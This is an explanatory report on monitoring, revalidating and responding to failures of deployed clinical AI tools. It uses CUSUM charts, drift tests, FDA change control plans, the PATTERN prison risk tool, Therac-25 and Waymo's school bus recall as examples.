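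Some cases are harder to detect than others, so a hospital with more difficult patients could get an alarm even if the tool hadn't changed. A risk-adjusted CUSUM allows for this by weighting each result according to the case's difficulty. If p is the expected chance of missing a case and R is the multiple by which the odds of a miss rise in the decline staff want to detect, the weight is ln(R ÷ (1 − p + Rp)) for a miss and ln(1 ÷ (1 − p + Rp)) for a detected case. With R set at 2, missing an easy case (p = 5%) adds 0.64, while missing a hard one (p = 40%) adds 0.36.

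### False alarms and delay

A lower limit detects a decline sooner but also produces more false alarms. For the sepsis example, these are the averages:

| Alarm limit | True cases before a false alarm | True cases to detect a doubled miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 (18 months) | 32 (3 months) |
| 3 | 630 (5 years) | 53 (5 months) |
| 4 | 1,900 (16 years) | 75 (7 to 8 months) |

Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, faced the same choice when they monitored how many newborn babies were in poor condition at a hospital in Bristol. Among women giving birth for the first time, raising the limit from 1.0 to 1.5 would have reduced false alarms from one every 1,730 births to one every 4,420, but increased the time needed to detect a 50% rise in the odds of poor condition from 710 births to 1,300. They kept the lower limit because they considered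 it worse to miss a real decline than to investigate a false one. Their choice is probably also right for a sepsis alert if the investigation begins with a quick check of the data.

Small hospitals may get no useful alarm from either limit. Hubig and colleagues simulated CUSUM charts for German hospitals with seven, 42 or 105 relevant patients a year. To set each limit, they simulated many years in which nothing had gone wrong, recorded the highest total in each, and chose a limit that only a small share of those years would exceed. When they simulated a decline, most charts for the smallest hospitals raised no alarm within a year. A hospital with seven relevant patients a year needs to pool its results with other hospitals or rely on audits.

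Monitoring more measures also produces more false alarms. Luis and colleagues ran two CUSUM charts, one for increases and one for decreases, for each finding that two X-ray tools could report, such as a mass or a calcified artery. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm. Monitoring 40 findings would take 80 charts, which would produce about four false alarms on average even if nothing had changed. Luis and colleagues got four alarms in total and acknowledge that some may be due to chance.

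The hospital can raise every limit to compensate, but this makes detection slower. To monitor ten independent measures with the same overall false alarm rate as one, the sepsis team would have to raise each limit from 3 to about 5.2. Detecting a doubled miss rate would then take about 100 cases instead of 53. It is usually better to set alarms on two or three measures that the hospital would act on, and to use the others only to help explain an alarm.

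### Testing for changes in the inputs

Input tests have the advantage of not needing diagnoses. Analysts compare a reference set of past inputs with a recent set, and estimate how often chance would produce such a large difference. This is easy for a single number, such as age, but an X-ray contains too many pixels to compare one by one. Kore and colleagues therefore used a neural network to reduce each image to 512 numbers. They calculated the maximum mean discrepancy, which is large when images resemble others in their own set more than those in the other set. Shuffling the images between the two sets many times, and recalculating the discrepancy each time, shows how large it can get by chance.

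They applied this method to 239,235 chest X-rays from Trillium Health Partners, the Canadian hospital group. A version that also used the model's predictions detected the first wave of COVID-19 after some delay, while the model's average AUROC hardly changed. So an input alarm doesn't always mean that performance has declined. The patients may have changed in a way that doesn't affect the model's performance, or an input that the model barely uses may have changed.

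But the stable AUROC isn't strong evidence that the model was still safe either. It was an average over 14 findings, and Kore and colleagues found in other tests that results for individual findings are more sensitive to change. Also, a program had extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports, and the program's accuracy may have changed during the pandemic.

The tests can also miss large changes. With 4,000 images in each set, the method detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. A 40% increase in men was detectable with 4,000 images but not with 500. The study's X-rays covered five years and averaged about 48,000 a year. At that rate, Trillium would need about a month to collect 4,000, while a clinic that takes 4,000 a year would need a year.

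Later studies are similarly mixed. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts deaths in seven Toronto hospitals. Their test detected harmful changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests; the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The same test did not detect a change when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which checks the blood for signs of heart damage.

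*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* used control charts to distinguish children's chest X-rays from adults', and one hospital dataset from another. These differences are large, and it is unclear whether such charts would detect a subtle change, like the mammography upgrade that roughly tripled an AI tool's recalls.

The number of images flagged as unusual can also mislead, because it depends on the threshold. Luis and colleagues set theirs so that nearly a tenth of the images would exceed it, so the 78 they flagged out of 898 X-rays aren't evidence of drift. The flags were still useful for quality control, since 90% of those X-rays had a real problem, such as poor positioning.

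*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a monitor, D3M, that is meant not to raise an alarm when a shift does no harm. This would reduce false alarms, but no method that uses only inputs can detect a change in how those inputs relate to outcomes. For example, if doctors start treating infections earlier, patients with the same vital signs may have a different risk of sepsis. The best use of an input test is the one Kore and colleagues suggest, deciding when to carry out a new audit.

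### Estimating accuracy from the tool's own confidence

If a tool gives well-calibrated probabilities, a hospital can estimate its accuracy without knowing who was ill. Suppose the tool flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and the average predicted risk is 40% for those patients and 2% for the other 900. The hospital should expect 40 true cases among the flagged patients and 18 missed cases among the rest. The estimated PPV is therefore 40%, and the estimated sensitivity is 40 ÷ 58, or 69%.

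The estimate can adapt to a new mix of patients, because the expected number of errors rises when more patients with uncertain predictions arrive. But the estimate is correct only if patients with the same predicted risk have the same true risk as before. Suppose a new infection doubles the true risk among the unflagged patients to 4%, without changing anything the tool measures. The tool now misses 36 cases and its sensitivity is 53%, but the estimate is still 69%.

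This is a serious weakness, because calibration is often the first thing to deteriorate. The method also fails if the tool is overconfident about a type of patient it has never seen, and it can't use a score that isn't a probability. Other monitors that work without diagnoses have failed too. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, none of them gave a reliable signal as the model's PPV fell. Lenders also lack outcomes while they wait to see who repays. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, 2025), written at American Express, proposes a control chart for such situations but tests it only on simulated data.

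A hospital can reasonably use these estimates between audits but should check them against each audit's results. If, for example, the estimated sensitivity is 69% but an audit finds 53%, the hospital should stop relying on the estimate until it has recalibrated the tool.

### Checking one model with five others

A hospital can also compare a tool's answers with those of other models that do the same job. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a commercial tool that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The team trained five models and counted how many agreed with the tool on each scan. The method needs only the scan and the tool's answer, so it works even if the vendor keeps the software secret.

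They tested it on 2,919 scans:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the tool | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

A radiologist who knew whether all five models agreed could have more confidence in the answer when they did and look again when they didn't.

However, all five models agreed with 138 of the tool's 592 errors, or 23%. If each model were wrong on a fifth of scans, as the tool was, and their mistakes were unrelated, all five would share only about one in 3,000 of the tool's errors. In practice, the models struggled with the same scans, mostly ones with very small bleeds or with features that looked like bleeding. Agreement therefore can't replace an audit, because the errors that all five models share look like the tool's most reliable results.

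The benefit also depends on how common bleeding is. When the tool reported a bleed, the extra check was worthwhile at every prevalence tested, from 5% to 30%. When it reported no bleed, the check was clearly worthwhile only at 30%. At 5%, the tool's negative answers were already 98% accurate, and unnecessary warnings outnumbered the likely corrections. These results assume that radiologists correct errors when warned, which the study didn't test.

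To monitor drift, a hospital could plot the rate of agreement on a control chart. A fall would be a good reason to investigate, but performance could also decline while agreement held steady, because a new scanner might cause all six models to make the same errors. The monitor also improved with more training data up to about 10,000 scans, which few hospitals could afford to label for each tool they buy. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a policy brief from the university where the team works, suggests that policymakers consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring. That would spread the cost, although a vendor's monitor might share more of its tool's weaknesses.

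### When the tool changes the outcomes

Even complete and timely outcome data can be misleading if the tool helps staff prevent the outcomes it predicts. Suppose that 100 patients would deteriorate without help. The tool flags 60 of them, and nurses save 30 of those 60. The hospital's records show 70 patients who deteriorated, of whom the tool had flagged 30. The tool's recorded sensitivity is 30 ÷ 70, or 43%, although it correctly identified 60% of the patients at risk.

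The recorded PPV falls as well. If the tool flagged 200 patients and 60 of them were really at risk, its true PPV is 30%. But only 30 of those 60 deteriorated, so the recorded PPV is 15%. A CUSUM based on these records could raise an alarm because the nurses had responded well. Conversely, if the nurses began to ignore alerts and saved only ten patients, the recorded sensitivity would rise to 56%.

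Hospitals have four main ways to deal with this, and each has a cost.

**Withholding alerts at random** from 10% of patients would show, from their outcomes, how accurate the tool is when nobody acts on it. But about six of the 60 patients would lose their alert, and about three of those six would deteriorate when an alert would have saved them. The group without alerts would also contain only about ten true cases, so sensitivity could be measured only to within 30 percentage points. Withholding alerts is hard to justify for a sepsis tool that seems to work, but easier if the benefit is uncertain and the intervention is minor, such as an extra follow-up appointment.

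Analysts can account for treatment by modeling which patients receive it. Suppose nurses had time to treat only half of the 200 flagged patients, chosen roughly at random, and prevented every deterioration among those they treated. Among the 100 untreated patients, 30 would deteriorate, which gives the correct positive predictive value (PPV) of 30%. In practice, nurses treat the sickest patients first, so analysts have to estimate each patient's chance of treatment and give more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones.

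Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* that this weighting requires records of everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Every kind of patient must also have some chance of going untreated, a condition that is less likely to hold the more accurate the tool is. In their simulations of a readmission model, a chart that ignored treatment was sometimes the fastest to detect a decline and sometimes one of the slowest. The best of the adjusted methods checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme, given each patient's characteristics and treatment. It needs no weights, but its alarms are harder to interpret, and a model that was poorly calibrated from the start can trigger one.

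Staff can track the share of alerts that a nurse answers and the time from alert to antibiotics. These figures are available quickly, and they aren't distorted when treatment prevents the outcome the tool predicted. But they can't show whether the tool flagged the right people, since nurses can respond promptly to a false alarm.

**Experts can review cases.** Clinicians who can't see the alerts can read a random sample of charts and judge whether each patient was at risk, including patients who recovered after treatment. This is probably the most practical check on accuracy for most hospitals, but it is slow and reviewers will sometimes disagree. Reviewers also have to judge what would have happened without treatment, so they should see only the record from before treatment began.

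## When should a tool be revalidated, and how is it updated safely?

A hospital should revalidate a tool on a fixed schedule and also whenever something happens that could change its performance. Scheduled checks catch slow decline and old mistakes that nobody has noticed, while the extra checks catch sudden changes that can't wait for the next scheduled one. If the tool has got worse, the hospital should usually try the smallest change that solves the problem, because every update can introduce new errors.

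### Calendar or trigger

The main advantage of revalidating on a fixed schedule is that it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. The VA's kidney models increasingly overestimated risk over nine years, without any single event that would have prompted a check. A fixed date is also easy to write into a law or contract. But a yearly review could come many months too late for a change like the mammography upgrade that tripled an AI tool's recalls, and it costs as much in a year when nothing has changed. US banking guidance no longer expects an annual review.

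Checking after specific events puts the effort where something has changed, but someone has to recognise the event and pass it on. These are the main triggers:

| Trigger | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New version | The vendor retrains the model | Run both versions on the same recent patients before switching |
| Changed inputs | A new scanner or laboratory test | Data checks, then accuracy on the first affected cases |
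| New population or use | The sepsis alert moves from the emergency department to the wards | Full local validation and a silent trial |
| Monitoring alarm | The miss rate seems to have doubled | Data checks, then an audit |
| Incident | A patient comes to harm after a missed alert | A review of similar cases |
| Changed standard of practice | Doctors start antibiotics earlier | Calibration, threshold and the timing of alerts |

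The two approaches work best together. Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond One-Time Validation*, propose scheduling checks often at first and less often as the hospital learns how fast things change, with extra checks after events and monitoring alarms. They think this might have reduced the Epic Sepsis Model's problems, but nobody has tested that. They all work for or own shares in a company that makes such devices and has applied for a patent on parts of the scheme. The idea is still sensible, because each kind of check covers a weakness of the others.

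As with monitoring, how often to revalidate should depend on the risk, and the intervals below are judgements.

| Risk | Example | Scheduled revalidation | Triggers that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Sepsis alert | After six months, then yearly | All six |
| Medium | Tool that sorts X-rays which radiologists then read | After a year, then every two years | All six |
| Low | Software that drafts letters for staff to check | Every three years | New version, new use, incident |

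A small site may not have enough cases to measure sensitivity well. A clinic with 30 septic patients a year would take about eight years to collect the 246 needed. It can still check its data feed and alert counts every year, and pool its cases with those of other sites.

### From a new threshold to retirement

Before changing a model, staff should look for a broken data feed. If lactate results have started arriving late, for example, a model adjusted to the delay will be wrong again once someone fixes the feed. If the data are sound, the hospital has several options, listed from least to most invasive.

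| Response | What it can fix | Confirmed cases needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Too many alerts or too many misses | 250 |
| Recalibration | Risks that are too high, too low or too extreme | 100 to 250 |
| Refitting | Inputs whose relation to the outcome has changed | 10 to 20 for each weight in a regression |
| Replacement | A model that lacks important inputs or has a better rival | 250 or more, as for any new tool |
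| Retirement | A tool that no longer helps | None beyond those that showed the problem |

A hospital that only wants fewer alerts can raise the threshold without knowing any outcomes, but it needs about 250 cases to estimate precisely how many more patients it will miss. Refitting a regression with 30 weights takes 300 to 600 cases, and refitting a neural network usually takes many more. Unless the hospital is replacing or retiring the tool, it also needs further patients to test the result.

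Recalibration keeps the model but corrects its probabilities. The usual method has two parameters, an intercept (a) and a slope (b):

New log odds = a + b × old log odds

To find a and b, an analyst fits a logistic regression to recent local patients, with the old log odds as the only input. A well-calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Suppose the analyst gets −0.6 and 0.8 instead, and a patient's old risk is 20%.

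1. The old log odds are ln(0.20 ÷ 0.80), or −1.386.
2. The new log odds are −0.6 + 0.8 × (−1.386), or −1.709.
3. The new odds are e^−1.709, or 0.181, so the new risk is 0.181 ÷ 1.181, or about 15%.

The same correction leaves a 5% risk at 5% but lowers a 60% risk to 43%. Correcting only the intercept, with the slope fixed at 1, is the same kind of adjustment as the prevalence correction. It needs the least data, because about 100 cases are enough to estimate the odds correction to within roughly 20%. For a model with an AUROC near 0.80, 100 cases give the slope only to within about 0.2, so the true slope could be 1 when the measured slope is 0.8. With 250 cases, the margin is about 0.12.

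Recalibration can't improve the AUROC, and for an on/off alert, changing the threshold can achieve the same result. In the example, an alert set at a recalibrated risk of 15% flags the same patients as one set at an original risk of 20%. Recalibration is worthwhile when clinicians read the probability itself, or when the hospital derives its threshold from the harm of a false alarm.

If the ranking has deteriorated, someone has to refit or replace the model. Hellmeier and colleagues point out that a hospital can stop using a poor device but usually can't retrain it, because retraining requires the maker's technical access and has regulatory consequences. They favour fine-tuning, which trains the existing model further on local data and can need relatively little of it. Rare outcomes remain a problem, and fine-tuning is practical only if staff can get the true diagnoses without much manual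 work for each update. They also prefer updating the model occasionally to letting it learn continuously, because the maker can then test and document each version.

Retirement is the right choice if the tool's net benefit is no better than having no alert and the vendor has no credible fix.

### How an update can do harm

**An update can help most patients and harm a few.** Suppose a new version of the sepsis alert finds 835 of 1,000 septic patients, up from 800. Among the 100 on dialysis, however, it finds only 70, down from 80.

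The best way to detect such a loss is to run both versions on the same patients and study the cases where they disagree. If the two versions were equally accurate for dialysis patients, there would be only about a 3% chance of a split as uneven as 14 patients found only by the old version and four found only by the new one. If the hospital instead tested each version on a separate group of 100 patients and got the same totals, the chance of a gap that large would be about 10%. Running both versions also lets clinicians read the charts of the 14 patients whom only the new version missed, which may show what went wrong.

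**Users may not expect the new errors.** Suppose an X-ray tool makes ten errors in 100 images, all among the 20 images that show a chest tube. Radiologists have learned to ignore the tool on those images and read 18 of the 20 correctly. They follow the tool on the other 80, so 98 of the final readings are correct. The vendor then fixes the chest-tube problem, and the new version makes only six errors, all on badly positioned images without tubes. If the radiologists keep their old habits, they still misread two chest-tube images and now also accept the tool's six errors. The tool's accuracy has risen from 90% to 94%, but the accuracy of the final readings has fallen from 98% to 92%. A release note should therefore list the kinds of images on which the new version makes errors, as well as the number of errors.

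**Retraining can undo a tool's success.** In the earlier example, nurses who responded to alerts saved 30 patients, which cut the recorded risk among flagged patients from 30% to 15%. A model retrained on these records would learn the lower figure. With an alert threshold of 20%, it would stop flagging such patients, and 30 more would deteriorate. The new records would show a 30% risk again, so the next retraining would bring the alerts back.

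Recalibration on the same records would cause the same problem. Hellmeier and colleagues say it is unclear whether fine-tuning can compensate for it, and they call for more research. Outcomes from a silent trial and expert reviews of individual cases are partial remedies, although the trial outcomes become outdated.

### Updates that the FDA authorises in advance

A maker that significantly changes a medical device normally has to submit it to the FDA again, which discourages frequent improvements. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the agency review future changes together with the original device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the final guidance for AI-enabled devices, recommends three parts:

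- **A description of modifications** lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- **A modification protocol** explains how the maker will develop, test and introduce each one.
- **An impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks, including bias.

In their summary *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain that the maker has to follow an authorised plan exactly. A change that falls outside the plan or fails its tests will usually need a new submission. The protocol should cover the data, the reasons for retraining, the acceptance criteria, and when to return to the old version. It should also include a check that an update doesn't worsen anything it wasn't meant to change. The guidance isn't legally binding, but departing from an authorised plan can break the law.

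One of the agency's examples is software that monitors intensive care patients' vital signs and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. StarFish Medical, an engineering consultancy, explains that the plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms as long as sensitivity stays within a preset non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of sensitivity the maker may accept. According to Brown and Szewczyk, adding a new kind of prediction would fall outside the plan.

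Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points, and the maker tests both versions on 250 patients who became unstable. The old version detected 225 of them and the new one 220. The new version missed eight patients that the old one detected, and detected three that the old one missed. The loss is 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 4.6 to a gain of 0.6, so the update passes because the whole interval is within the margin. But if each of five updates lost 2 points and the maker compared each one only with the previous version, the device would lose 10 points without failing a test. The maker should also compare each update with the originally authorised version. The guidance offers some protection because it calls for an assessment of the changes' combined effect.

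A hospital still has to test updates made under a PCCP. The maker's test data should come from several sites, but good results there don't establish that the update works on a particular hospital's patients or that its threshold still suits them. Labelling should explain what changed and what evidence supports it, so that staff know what to test. Before buying, a hospital should ask whether updates install automatically, how much notice it will get, and whether it can run the new version silently beside the old one and go back if necessary. A PCCP covers only software that the FDA reviews as a device. For other tools, the hospital has to get commitments on these points in its contract.

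Plans can include local changes, for a single site or patient, as well as changes to every copy of a device. If each of the 95 organisations that used version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model in August 2025 had localised it once, there would be 95 sets of parameters under one version number. A study from one hospital would then describe a slightly different tool from the one its neighbour uses. A new release from the vendor might also require every site to localise and validate again. A hospital should record the vendor's version, its own parameters, the threshold and the date of each change, and include all four in any study or incident report.

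### PATTERN and the annual review

The best-documented case of scheduled revalidation comes from US federal prisons. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to review, validate and publish its risk assessment system every year. The system's risk tool, PATTERN, gives prisoners points for 15 factors, such as age, criminal history, misconduct and completed programmes. Separate scales for men and women predict any rearrest or return to federal prison within three years, and rearrest for violence. Each prisoner's total points determine whether they are classed as minimum, low, medium or high risk.

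The risk level affects when people leave prison. Eligible prisoners earn ten days of credit for every 30 days in the scheme, and those who stay at minimum or low risk earn 15. People at medium or high risk must petition the warden before the credits can count towards early release, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

Staff began using version 1.2 in January 2020. The first annual review, the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), found so many errors that it postponed the revalidation. The scoring instructions gave women twice the intended points for criminal history on the violence scale. The developers had also built the model from wrongly coded data, for example counting each day of work in prison industries as a separate completed programme.

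Correcting the data changed 37 of 60 scoring weights. In a test on people in prison in November 2020, the corrections moved 10.9% of men and 9.8% of women to a different risk level. Of the men, 5,130 crossed the line between low and medium risk. The developers' published AUROCs, 0.77 to 0.79, did not reveal the problem because they came from an analysis that used the intended points, and so tested a slightly different tool from the one staff were using.

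| Review | Release years tested | Main problem found | Change to the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | None | Scoring and coding errors | Version 1.2-R corrected the scoring instructions |
| December 2021 | 2014–2017 | Unreliable hand scoring, racial differences | Automated scoring and version 1.3 |
| March 2023 | 2018 | Racial differences | None |
| August 2024 | 2019 | Racial differences, some of them larger | None |

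After the first review, the Bureau of Prisons reassessed 1,745 people whose risk levels were affected by the scoring mistakes. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) then reported that over 20% of the risk levels staff had calculated by hand differed from the computed ones. The Bureau automated the scoring in August 2021 and adopted version 1.3, with new weights, in April 2022. These errors had been there from the start and had no trigger, so a hospital that revalidated only after changes or alarms could easily have missed similar ones.

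The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) reports the latest results, which cover 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019. Scores from their last assessment had AUROCs of 0.745 to 0.776. On the general scale, 9.6% of minimum-risk men were rearrested or returned to prison within three years, compared with 77.5% of high-risk men, so the tool still separates people by risk well.

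But the tool's errors differ by race, and some are growing. The general scale increasingly overestimated Black men's risk relative to white men's. Among people released in 2014 and 2015, Black and white men with the same score showed no significant difference in reoffending. In the 2016 group, Black men were about 2 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same score, and the gap grew to 3 points in 2017 and 6.6 points in 2019. On the same comparison, the scale underestimated Native American men's risk by 12.5 points. The violence scale, by contrast, underestimated Black men's risk by 4.9 points. These figures rely mostly on arrests, so changes in policing could account for some of the trend.

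Recalibrating the scale separately for each racial group could remove the average gaps, but two people with identical records would then get different risk estimates because of their race, which would be hard to defend legally. The National Institute of Justice is exploring other statistical methods and the use of reconvictions instead of arrests. In 2024, almost three years after the December 2021 review made the problem a priority, the institute called it its leading concern about PATTERN. The law had forced the department to keep measuring the gaps, but they had not closed.

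The reviews are also slow, because researchers have to wait three years to see who reoffends. All the people tested so far left prison before PATTERN came into use, so researchers calculated their scores from old records. The next group, released in the year to September 2020, will be the first to include people whose scores could have affected their release. The pandemic changed releases and arrests that year, which will make the results harder to interpret.

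As of January 2026, the latest PATTERN review on the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page was from August 2024, 17 months earlier. The gaps between reviews had already grown from 11 months to 15 and then 17. GAO nevertheless concluded that the Justice Department had validated PATTERN annually, as the law requires.

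## What should happen when a deployed tool fails?

Staff should first protect the people at risk, then stop the tool from doing more harm, and only then look for the cause. They can do this quickly only if the hospital has already decided who may switch the tool off and how the ward will work without it. Someone also has to notice the failure, which is often the hardest step.

### Why failures go unnoticed

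A nurse can tell when an infusion pump has stopped, but when a sepsis alert does not fire for a patient who turns out to have sepsis, the case looks like a difficult diagnosis. Suppose a hospital has 25 septic patients a month across ten wards, and a data fault lowers the alert's sensitivity from 80% to 60%. Misses rise from five a month to ten across the hospital, but on a typical ward they rise from one every two months to one a month, which nobody there is likely to notice. Confirming the misses is also slow, because Kopanitsa estimates that hospitals usually take days to weeks to establish from codes or charts which patients had sepsis.

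Errors by driverless cars can be just as hard to spot. In autumn 2025, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, repeatedly passed school buses in Austin, Texas, that had their stop signs out. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the bus drivers hadn't reported these incidents to the school district. The district's police found the pattern when a similar case in Atlanta prompted them to review video from the buses. A single incident looks like ordinary careless driving, and Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, as School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety researcher Koopman suspects that the same failures go unseen where buses have no cameras.

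A hospital should let staff report a suspected fault in the tool without proof. Anyone who reviews a late diagnosis should also check what the tool displayed at the time, because two similar errors on different wards may be the only early sign of a fault.

### What to arrange in advance

Marcus Schabacker, who heads the US patient safety nonprofit ECRI, told hospitals in November 2026 to settle who has authority over a tool before they introduce it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) divides that authority into three decisions. For the sepsis alert, a hospital might assign them like this:

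| Decision | Who takes it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Override one output | The nurse or doctor treating the patient | Their own judgement |
| Suspend the tool | The senior clinician on duty, day or night | A reasonable suspicion |
| Restore the tool | The clinical lead and a data analyst, with someone who had no part in buying it | A known cause and a tested fix |

Suspending a tool should be easier than restoring it. Clinicians must also have the technical means to suspend it at any hour, including when the vendor's office is closed. *AI in Long-Term Care*, a framework for care homes, lists "responsibility without authority" among the ways a response fails.

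The tool also needs a fallback with enough staff. Suppose an AI tool reports 400 normal X-rays a week without a radiologist. If a radiologist needs two minutes for each, suspending the tool adds about 13 hours of work a week. A department that has already cut those hours won't have enough staff to take over the work.

When a tool fails, staff must be able to do the task without it, and there is some evidence that they can lose the skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced a tool for finding polyps. In colonoscopies done without the tool, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. Differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. Still, a hospital can reasonably ask staff to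 do some cases without the tool and compare their results over time.

The hospital can test these arrangements with drills. It can switch off the sepsis alert for a planned hour, once on a weekday and once at night, and measure how long staff take to reach the person with authority, tell the wards and start manual screening.

### The response in order

Suppose that on 3 March a hospital's laboratory starts reporting lactate in a new unit without telling the team responsible for the sepsis alert. A dangerous result that used to arrive as 36 now arrives as 4, which the software treats as harmless. On 13 March, a doctor notices that two very sick patients had low scores.

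1. **Recognise the incident.** The doctor reports the suspicion, and the senior clinician on duty treats it as an incident without waiting for a third case.
2. **Protect the people affected now.** Nurses check current patients by hand, starting with those who have had a lactate test, because a low score may have falsely reassured someone.
3. **Contain the failure.** The senior clinician suspends the alert, and the wards return to their earlier screening method.
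4. **Preserve the evidence.** Staff save the logs, the inputs as they arrived, the scores, and the exact version, threshold and local parameters. If the vendor hosts the tool, they ask it to do the same before it installs any update.
5. **Find others already affected.** A hospital with 10,000 stays a year, 300 of them with sepsis, would have had about 270 stays in those ten days, eight of them with sepsis. Staff rerun the alert with the correct lactate values and read the chart of every patient it should have flagged. Some of these patients may already be at home.
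6. **Investigate.** Analysts reproduce one of the low scores from the saved inputs, then correct only the unit. If the score rises above the threshold, they have good evidence of the cause. They also ask why the daily data checks missed the change.
7. **Notify.** The hospital tells the vendor, the regulator where the law requires it, and any patient who may have come to harm. It should warn the vendor before the investigation ends, because other hospitals may have the same fault.
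8. **Correct the cause.** Here that means converting the unit and adding a check on the range of lactate results. Retraining the model would be a mistake.
9. **Decide on return to use.** The group with authority to restore the tool reviews the evidence, usually after another silent run.

During an incident, several of these steps overlap. Staff can save the logs while nurses check patients, and the first warning to the vendor should go out the same day.

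Suspension is only one way to contain a failure.

| Measure | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Override | An isolated error that staff can recognise | Staff have to catch every repeat |
| Restrict | A failure with a clear boundary, such as one scanner | The boundary may be wrong |
| Roll back | A failure that began with an update | The old version's faults return |
| Suspend | An unknown cause or possible serious harm | People lose the tool's benefit |

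Rolling back wouldn't help in the lactate example, because the problem came from a change in the laboratory, not in the tool. Restricting a tool's use is often a good compromise while the developer works on a fix. Waymo did this in April 2026, according to records from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. It tightened its weather limits and updated its maps because its software could let cars drive into standing water. In another recall that year, Waymo restricted freeway driving after finding that its cars might enter closed construction zones at speed, according to NHTSA.

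People may hesitate to suspend a tool that might be working properly, but with a good fallback, an unnecessary suspension usually does little harm compared with leaving a broken tool running. The hospital in the example has about six septic patients a week. If the alert normally catches 60% of them, a needless one-week suspension would leave three or four patients without an alert, and manual screening would find some of those. Suspension might do more harm if the tool does something that staff can't do themselves.

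A few successful tests aren't enough to justify returning a failed tool to use. As with audits, even 300 cases without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of about 1%, and 30 can't rule out 10%.

### A radiotherapy machine returned to use too soon

The Therac-25 accidents show what can happen when a hospital returns a machine to use before anyone has explained its failure. The machine used conventional software, not AI, but Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) documents the response in unusual detail.

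On 21 March 1986, a Therac-25 radiotherapy machine in Tyler, Texas, gave a patient a massive overdose, then shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54." The hospital took it out of use. Engineers from the maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, tested it for a day and couldn't reproduce the message. The company told the hospital it knew of no similar accidents, although it had investigated one in Ontario the year before. The hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later, under the same operator, the machine gave another patient an overdose and displayed the same message, and both patients died.

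This time, the hospital's physicist stopped treatment at once and worked with the operator to retrace what she had typed. The fault appeared only when she corrected a setting within a few seconds, so slower tests had never triggered it. The maker first had hospitals disable the key operators used for such corrections. In January 1987, a different software fault caused another fatal overdose, in Washington State. The maker's later corrections included hardware that could block an overdose whatever the software did.

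A hospital with a failing AI tool should be wary when a vendor can't reproduce the problem, because the vendor's tests may have left out the condition that causes it. The hospital should also ask the vendor in writing whether other sites have reported similar problems.

### Waymo and Austin's school buses

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A Waymo car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on, the first case Waymo later traces to the fault |
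| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after the Atlanta case |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a fix outside its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 20 November | Austin's school district counts five more violations since 5 November and demands a pause during bus hours |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes another Austin bus |
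| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a review of whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo gives its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company wrote. Its software had long included a feature that moves a car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most cars in mid-September changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to this fault and no collisions.

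Waymo's monitoring found the September case without a citation or a complaint, and its engineers identified the cause in October. Even so, every car had the fix only 56 days after the first known case. The recall came more than three weeks later and did not change how the cars drove. A software recall is often a legal record of a fix the maker has already installed.

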